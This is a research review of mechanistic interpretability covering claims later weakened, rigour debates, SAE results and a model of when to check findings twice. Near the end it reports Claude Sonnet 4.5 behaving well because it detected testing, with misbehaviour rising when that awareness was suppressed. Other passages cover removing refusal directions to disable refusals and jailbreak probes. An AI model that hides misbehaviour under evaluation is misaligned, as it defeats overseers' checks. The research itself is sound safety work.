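Agents already make results easier to reproduce, and newer models probably make fewer coding errors than those in the February study. But agents also produce new claims. Mechanist reported finding separate attention heads that help small models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. To measure the variety of its ideas, the team had it generate 140 hypotheses in each of four fields. Each hypothesis that turns into a paper adds to the work of checking. Neither study tested whether agents can think of a network for which an explanation has to be false, as Wu and colleagues did.

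The balance therefore depends on how people use the agents. If they use the time saved to produce more findings, doubtful results will accumulate faster. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for judging results, even though Mechanist can run without human involvement. It would also help to hide the expected conclusion from the checking agent and to have a person compare each verdict with the number it is based on, which would have taken a few seconds for the Mary replication.

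## Headline claims that were later weakened or revised

Several of the field's best-known claims look weaker now than when they were published, usually because another team ran a test that the first had not. A claim can weaken in three ways. The observation may be wrong, for example because of a bug. It may be right but interpreted too strongly. Or the result may hold in the original models but not in others.

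### Causal tracing as a guide to editing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points.

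Further tracing pointed to the blocks of neurons in the middle layers. To test this, the team built an editing method called ROME, which rewrites the weights of one such block so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result seemed to support using tracing to decide where to edit.

Eleven months later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit, one fact at a time, using 652 facts and the model GPT-J. If it does, edits to layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked,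 and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which weakens this test because it leaves little variation to explain. But the team also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only after averaging over many facts. Both averages favoured the early-to-middle layers, which hid the mismatch that a fact-by-fact comparison would have exposed. ROME still works, and Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one can override the others. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any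 fact, which was already some reason to doubt that a fact has only one good place to edit.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed that particular neurons in BERT express particular facts. They gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most rewordings of a fact, about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for being very active had an effect of only about 1%.

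Three years later, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They looked for neurons behind the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those", and found one for each. Grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely, but it also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together.

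These edits also rarely changed the model's answer. Suppressing the neurons for this kind of agreement overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. A 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 down to only 0.43, which may still be the highest. Similarly, when Dai and colleagues tried to insert a new fact in the original paper by rewriting the weights attached to these neurons, it became the model's top answer in only 34.4% of cases.

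Niu and colleagues found related problems with ROME. After they changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They concluded that these blocks of neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

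This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge", since one could say that a model knows grammar too. The Canada and dentist examples are better evidence because they matter whatever one calls the stored pattern. The finding that the neurons affect how likely the model is to state a fact still holds. Dai and colleagues, who called their studies preliminary, could have caught the problem by running the search on something other than facts and counting how often the answer changed.

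### Finding what a model knows without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that reads what a model knows without anyone labelling the right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The probe gives the statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training minimises

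(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and few other features do. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labelled answers.

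A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy this objective perfectly. For example, a probe could set p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 whenever the question contains the letter z, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms of the objective are then zero for every question, although the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

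The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the team tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The effect depends on how prominent the distraction is, as a model trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

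Farquhar and colleagues got good accuracy on ordinary prompts, in line with the original paper, so that result still holds, but the argument for why the method worked failed. Comparing CCS with a simpler method would have raised doubts earlier. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with noticing, from the original paper's numbers, that a standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation does 97% to 98% as well without the consistency rule. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up, accepts that CCS relied on the implicit assumption that knowledge would be the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between the "yes" and "no" wording.

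### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, which continue repeated text, might also account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th.

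Across 34 models, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which a measure of in-context learning suddenly improved. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, improved little until the researchers changed their design to make such heads possible. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers didn't remove heads from their largest models, and they called the evidence for those models correlational and the general claim a hypothesis.

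Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used the more common meaning of in-context learning, in which a model sees worked examples of a task and is tested on a new one. They gave the model ten examples and tested it on an eleventh. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Adding those outputs to the model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples.

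Yin and Steinhardt found that, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but a few heads belong to both groups. When the researchers left the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters was about as harmful as removing random heads.

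On the original measure, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two and said which one they were measuring, but they expected them to go together on average. Measuring both abilities and separating the overlapping heads would have shown that the two don't go together.

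Earlier, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had reported that some of the most influential heads on such tasks did not behave like induction heads on repeated random text. However, Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and they never saw the reverse.

The narrower claim, that induction heads copy repeated sequences, has held up well. In comments published with the original paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported finding such heads reliably in two-layer models. He replaced the supporting first-layer head's attention with a rule that always attends to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing that head. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and a refinement added another 10%. Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Redwood Research's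 later causal scrubbing tests showed that the standard account of how the heads work was incomplete, but didn't cast doubt on the claim that they copy repeated sequences.

### Refusal as a single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. For each model, they calculated one direction from the difference between two sets of average activations. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from every layer largely disabled their refusals, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. They called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

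Eight months later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that many directions could control refusal. The team found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. A five-dimensional cone contains every combination of five mutually perpendicular directions with no negative weights. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested whether they controlled refusal.

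*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other research that separates refusal from the model's recognition of harm. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a cleverly worded prompt stops it from refusing.

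These results are compatible with the original experiment, which showed that one direction is enough to control refusal. They contradict only the stronger interpretation that only one such direction exists. Searching for a second direction at right angles to the first would have tested that interpretation in 2024.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a more serious problem with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Removing a direction calculated at the end of the prompt overturned only 4% of refusals on new requests. Removing a direction averaged over the model's written reasoning overturned 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. A team that counted refusals without reading the answers would have reported a success. The earlier result failed to generalise to this model, and no check in 2024 could have revealed that, because OpenAI hadn't released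 the model yet.

### Planning in poems, re-examined in 2026

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that features for a planned rhyme were active at the line break, before Claude began the line that ends with the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce this on open models 18 months later. It obtained a curve with the same shape as one from the original experiments, but none of its probes detected features for the planned word at the line break.

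This does not refute the original claim, because the study used different models and suggests that planning may require larger ones. Planning may also have been present but missed by the tools. The study warns that an intervention can distort the behaviour that researchers use to measure its effect, so matching the curve is weak evidence of planning.

The original paper was hard to reproduce because it omitted the strengths of its interventions and the model's normal probabilities for the words, which the new team had to work out by trial. Anthropic could have included a table of those values with very little effort, and running the test on one open model would have given outsiders something to compare with.

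### How the claims weakened

| Claim | Time to the later test | What went wrong | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | 11 months | Interpretation too strong | Tracing shows where information passes, and ROME changes the targeted answer |
| A few neurons store each fact | 37 months | Interpretation too strong | The neurons affect the probability of the answer |
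| CCS finds what a model knows | 12 months | Interpretation too strong | Good accuracy on ordinary prompts |
| Induction heads drive most in-context learning | 35 months | Interpretation too strong for learning from examples | Induction heads matter on the original measure |
| One direction controls refusal | 8 months (cones), 27 months (GPT-OSS) | Interpretation too strong, then failure to generalise | One direction is enough in the original models |
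| Claude plans rhymes at the line break | 18 months | Features not found in other models, for unknown reasons | The shape of one causal result |
| Induction heads copy repeated sequences | None (tested by outsiders before publication) | Nothing so far | The claim itself |

None of these later tests showed that the original observation was false. Several earlier cases are similar, including the "nonlinear" board in Othello-GPT, the interpretability scores of SAEs on random networks, the misleading direction in GPT-2 small and the two accounts of group multiplication. In each, people could reproduce most of the measurements but disagreed about what they meant.

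Rerunning the original code would therefore have missed most of these problems. The useful checks measured something the first team hadn't, such as changes in answers instead of changes in probabilities. A more general example is *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tested attention heads that had passed three common checks: removing the head hurt performance, a probe could read the relevant information from it, and restoring its output recovered the performance. Passing all three did not guarantee that the head's output would do the same job when moved to another prompt.

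### Retractions and corrections

All of these revisions appeared in separate papers, and none was a retraction. The only formal correction found in these cases, dated September 2022, is in the change log of Olsson and colleagues' paper. It fixes a definition that had reversed the order of two tokens and adds a detail about how the team measured copying. The log lists no change to the results.

If a paper's measurement is sound but its interpretation is too strong, it needs a dated note linking to the later work, like Anthropic's on ghost grads, rather than a retraction. Without such a note, a reader of the paper on knowledge neurons may not learn that another team found grammar neurons in the same way. The authors could add one even if they disagreed with the criticism.

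### Why these cases give no error rate

The table can't be used to estimate how often the field's findings fail, because its seven claims aren't a random sample. It includes six of them because they were famous and somebody contested them, and all six became weaker or remain in doubt. It includes the seventh, the copying result, because it held up. If 50 of 1,000 papers made claims that later failed, a sample drawn only from those 50 would have a failure rate of 100%, although the true rate was 5%.

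The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because famous papers attract critics who eventually find their mistakes, while an obscure paper with a worse error may never be checked again. The same selection may explain why the table contains no false observations, because a bug in a widely used result has a good chance of being found before the claim becomes a headline.

To estimate an error rate, researchers would need a random sample of papers and a definition of failure fixed in advance. They would also need to report overstated interpretations separately from false observations. Otherwise the induction-head paper, which labelled its main claim a hypothesis, would count the same as a paper whose numbers came from a bug.

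## Deciding how much rigour a young field can afford

Without knowing how often published findings turn out to be wrong, nobody can work out from past results how much checking interpretability needs. People have argued instead about what kind of field it is. Those who compare it to early microscopy want freedom to explore, while those who think it already has working methods want researchers to agree on some rules.

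### Looking before measuring

Olah and Jermyn make the best argument for patience. Physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a specific rival theory because they have good reason to think the truth is on their short list of theories. One well-chosen number is then enough to distinguish between them. Interpretability researchers have no such list. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain where the Sun gets its energy. Nobody knew about nuclear reactions then, so even a perfect test of the available theories would only have identified the best of several wrong ones.

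On this view, researchers first have to find out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number carries too little information to help much. Olah and Jermyn also suspect that people like numbers partly because they are easy to defend. Most researchers were trained in mature fields, where the standard measures work and anyone who reports them is at least doing science. In a young field, the habit of relying on standard measures can lead them to measure the wrong thing carefully. Olah and Jermyn don't object to measurement itself, and they admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work too.

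Interpretability has examples of both problems. Nobody had thought of the right labels for Othello-GPT's board until Nanda looked at individual neurons. In 2024, requiring good scores on the two SAEBench metrics that Chanin later rejected would have rewarded worse SAEs.

### Cells, spectra and canals

Olah and Jermyn support their argument with examples from the history of science, some of which fit better than others. The discovery of cells fits well. Hooke published his drawing of cork in 1665, but biologists only began to agree around 1840 that plants and animals consist of cells. He had seen the empty walls of dead plant cells and could not have known their significance. His drawing was still correct, and requiring statistics at that stage would have added nothing.

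Spectral lines fit less well. These are narrow bands of colour that a hot gas emits, or that are missing from sunlight. Olah and Jermyn say they only really became quantitative when Niels Bohr connected them to electron orbits, which was in 1913. But Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped more than 500 lines in sunlight a century earlier, and Anders Ångström measured the wavelengths of hydrogen's lines very precisely in the 1860s. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher, noticed that four of them fit a simple formula:

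wavelength = 364.56 nm × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

With n = 3, the formula gives 656.2 nanometres, almost exactly the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Balmer couldn't explain why it worked, but Bohr's theory later did, which was a large part of the theory's appeal. So physicists made precise measurements for decades before anyone had the right hypothesis, and those measurements helped Bohr find it.

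Superconductivity, another of Olah and Jermyn's examples, was also discovered through measurement, when Heike Kamerlingh Onnes measured the electrical resistance of very cold mercury in 1911. These cases do support their warning about choosing the right measure. Physicists already understood wavelength and resistance, and anyone with the equipment could get the same values, which is not yet true of an SAE's interpretability score.

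The examples are also all successes. Around 1900 the astronomer Percival Lowell drew detailed maps of hundreds of straight canals on Mars. His maps had plenty of complex structure, but the canals did not exist, and the structure came from the eye joining up faint marks. Olah and Jermyn require researchers to rule out other sources of a pattern, which would exclude the canals, but this is much easier to do in hindsight.

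### What follows from Kuhn

Kuhn described preparadigmatic periods without recommending them, so calling the field preparadigmatic doesn't settle how much rigour it needs. Daniel Tan wrote in his 2024 post *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* that Kuhn thought research at this stage amounts to gathering facts more or less at random. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* quoted another passage, in which Kuhn says that a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that researchers have come to see as acute. If that is right, researchers need to agree on some problems before any paradigm can win, which is an argument for shared tests.

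Lee Sharkey, an early developer of SAEs, rejects the label in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a post from June 2025. He argues that the field inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from neuroscience. In 1959, neuroscientists were already looking for the inputs that most excite a neuron, and they have long burned, cooled or stimulated parts of the brain to see what changes. The field also took its standards for a good result from neuroscience. One team reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the human brain in 2005, and another reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

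Sharkey concedes that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it preparadigmatic. But if interpretability took its methods from neuroscience, it also took on their known weaknesses. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 1970s computer chip whose workings engineers understand completely. When they disabled one transistor at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only the game Donkey Kong from running. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were dedicated to Donkey Kong, but the chip has no such transistors. Interpretability researchers can learn from this experiment whether or not their field has a paradigm.

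### Reasons to agree on tests now

Potts is sympathetic to Olah and Jermyn but worries that, without benchmarks, attention goes to fashionable work and to well-known groups whatever they do. An unknown researcher with an odd idea can get a hearing by doing well on a benchmark. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained more harshly, blaming the field's direction on a culture of genius worship.

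Potts also doubts that the free period will end by itself. Potts started out in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" and not yet a theory. Linguists have studied it intensively ever since, and a running joke among them is that it is still a program. This one example shows that a field can stay in this state for decades, but not that interpretability will do the same.

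Potts grants that benchmarks can push people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones, and proposes making many cheap benchmarks like *AxBench*. Potts thinks Anthropic could afford a new variant every week. A disposable benchmark does less harm if it is flawed, since nobody has spent years optimising for it. But someone still has to notice the flaw, and Chanin's audit of SAEBench came after many researchers had used that benchmark.

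A discussion on LessWrong raised a different reason for caution. Most machine learning researchers can manage with weak statistics because public benchmarks soon expose a method that doesn't work. Interpretability researchers often bring the same habits to their work, but they have no score for whether they have understood a network. One participant suggested testing methods on models whose mechanisms are known in advance. InterpBench, which Lan and colleagues recommend, provides 86 small models of this kind. The reply was that nobody can be sure which algorithm a normally trained model has learned, while a model forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble a real one. Barez and colleagues also list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective right answer.

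Known-answer tests are still useful because a method that fails on an easy artificial model will probably fail on a real one, though passing is weaker evidence that the method will work on a real model.

Lan and colleagues still want minimal standards now. They respond to the objection that it's too early by arguing that first drafts will at least show where people disagree, and that the literature may grow too large and varied to organise later. Others object that methods change too fast, but Lan and colleagues answer that patching, steering and the search for circuits have lasted, much as good programming habits have lasted longer than particular tools.

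Lan and colleagues point to a precedent in biology. In 2001, biologists published a list of the minimum information needed when reporting a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The list set no threshold for a good result. A standard like that suits a field that doesn't yet know which measures are right. Requiring papers to state how many heads were tested will still make sense if everyone changes their mind about circuits, but requiring a circuit to recover 80% of performance may not. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

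### The bet on sparse autoencoders

The rush to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a test case for these arguments. By Potts's account, people who talked about mechanistic interpretability between May 2024 and March 2025 often meant only SAEs. Potts publicly called the rush premature in August 2024 and thinks the field should have pursued a wider range of approaches.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now broadly agrees about its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it made significant tactical errors in 2024. It had worked on making SAEs reproduce a model's activations more accurately while using few features. But nobody knew how accurate they needed to be, and the team feels it learned little about the main question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It learned far more when it applied SAEs to a task.

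One such job was detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of the same team, trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do well because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in the training data. But an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fit it but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

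Kantamneni and Engels had a similar experience in Nanda's mentoring programme. They first posted early results and then wrote the more rigorous paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe the paper's results as substantially more negative than the post's. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but the apparent gains kept disappearing as the baselines improved. For example, SAE probes beat the baselines only 2.2% of the time when both used the last token of a text. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too.

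So loose standards did waste effort. The case for speed is that the correction came quickly once outsiders had good SAEs to test. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, and *AxBench*, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues all used it in tests published between January and March 2025. Smith and colleagues published theirs as informal notes because they didn't think the results suited a paper. Stricter standards might have delayed both the SAEs and the negative results about them.

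But the correction could have come sooner. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small had been public since February 2024, and training a linear probe for comparison takes minutes. A test on such a small model would not have been conclusive, but it could have reduced enthusiasm for SAEs. Even in February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs did not help on a practical task. Either few people had run the comparison or few had published the results.

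The reaction may have gone too far as well. Potts, a critic of SAEs, compares it to giving up carpentry on learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results concern acting on concepts researchers already know, and that SAEs are more promising for discovering unknown ones. This fits the one positive result from Smith and colleagues, whom SAEs helped to spot misleading patterns in their data. Simple methods can find such patterns too, but Kantamneni and Engels say it was considerably easier with SAEs. Prompting still beat the relabelled SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*, but the paper notes that the comparison may be unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

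On this evidence, the field lost up to a year on its most popular method, though nobody can say what the researchers who worked on it would have found otherwise. The loss came from so many groups committing themselves to the method before anyone had published a simple comparison. Fast exploration did not cause it. Kantamneni and Engels explored quickly and found the problem within months.

### When a second check pays

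A rough calculation shows how much checking is worthwhile. The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 20 of every 100 leads are true. A quick check, such as patching one component on a few dozen prompts, passes 90% of the true leads and 40% of the false ones. That leaves 18 true and 32 false leads, so only 36% are true. A second, independent check passes 90% of the remaining true leads and 10% of the remaining false ones. That leaves 16.2 true and 3.2 false, so about 84% are true.

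Let V be the value of publishing a true finding, L the cost of publishing a false one, and c the cost of the second check. If the author publishes everything that passes the quick check, each finding is worth on average

0.36V − 0.64L.

If the author runs the second check and publishes only what passes, each is worth

(0.36 × 0.9)V − (0.64 × 0.1)L − c = 0.324V − 0.064L − c.

The second amount is larger than the first when

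0.576L > c + 0.036V.

The left side is the harm the check prevents by catching false findings. The right side is the resources the check uses plus the value of the true findings it wrongly rejects.

To compare different uses, suppose the check takes 5 working days and a true finding saves other people 50. The right side is then 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 days, and the check is worthwhile if a published error wastes more than about 12 days. A false forum note might waste a day for each of three readers, while a false paper might waste two working weeks for each of ten researchers, or 100 days in total. The harm from wrongly releasing a dangerous model can't be expressed well in working days, so the 10,000 in the table stands for something very large.

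| Use of the finding | Cost of an error (L) | Average value without the second check | Average value with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum note | 3 days | +16 days | +11 days |
| Paper that others build on | 100 days | −46 days | +5 days |
| Evidence for releasing a model | 10,000 days | −6,382 days | −629 days |

The forum note should be posted without the second check. For the paper, the same check makes publication slightly useful instead of harmful. For the release decision, it helps a great deal but isn't enough, because 16% of the findings that pass are false. A third check as good as the second would raise the share of true findings to about 98%, but relying on those findings would still do more harm than good, with an average gain of about 49 days and an average loss of about 215.

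True evidence about a model's safety is presumably worth more than 50 days. But even if it were worth 1,000 days, the average loss from a finding that had passed only two checks, about 1,650 days, would exceed the average gain of 835.

The result depends heavily on the second check being independent of the first, so a quick check of a different kind can be more useful than a slow repeat. Suppose the second check uses the same prompts and the same kind of ablation as the first, and so passes 80% of the false findings that got through. Only 39% of the findings that pass both checks are then true, compared with 36% before the second check. The second check is then worth doing only if an error would waste more than about 53 days. The tests on the group networks shared a weakness in this way, as the causal tests for cosets also succeeded on networks that had no useful cosets.

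Under the formula, skipping the check is better when a true finding is valuable enough, because the check rejects 10% of true findings. If a false finding wastes 100 days, this happens when V exceeds about 1,460 days, as it might for an idea that opens up a new line of research. Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this point with Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. In practice, though, the author of such an idea can post it as unconfirmed, with the failed check included, instead of publishing it as a finding or discarding it. This keeps much of the idea's value and reduces the harm if it is wrong.

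The hardest problem to fix is that the author spends the five days on the check, while readers lose the hundred if the finding is false. An author who thinks only of the next paper will therefore check too little, even if everyone agrees on the numbers. A researcher who still hopes to understand networks completely, and who helped train language models with unusually simple circuits, describes the same incentive. In this researcher's account, every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them gradually. But a paper that gets an old result under a stricter test looks no more impressive than the original, so few people want to write it. The researcher proposes that the field give such papers more credit.

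### Matching the checks to the use

People usually end up using a finding for something its author didn't have in mind. Someone posts a note, another team builds a method on it, and a company may eventually cite the method in a safety report. An error would do more harm at each step, but the evidence stays the same unless somebody adds to it. Whoever puts a finding to a more serious use is usually best placed to run the next check, because they know what they need it to show. For example, the first team to build a monitor on a feature described in a forum note should test that feature on its own data before writing any other code.

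Release decisions already use this kind of evidence. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, which was suspicious. The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and behaved well for that reason. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

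The evidence needed here depends on whether the finding suggests a problem or suggests that the model is safe. If the 8% had been a side effect of disturbing the model, acting on it would have meant some extra testing for Anthropic. Subtracting random directions of the same size is an easy way to look for such an effect. A warning is therefore worth following up after one or two checks. If the team had found nothing and taken that as evidence that the model was safe, an error could have had far worse consequences.

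A company that wants to use "we looked inside and found nothing" as a reason to release a model has to know how often its method misses a real problem. It can estimate this by training models with hidden faults and asking a team that hasn't been told about the faults to find them. Even if the team succeeded on all 20 of 20 such models, the method could still miss up to 14% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence, and faults that nobody planted may be harder to find.
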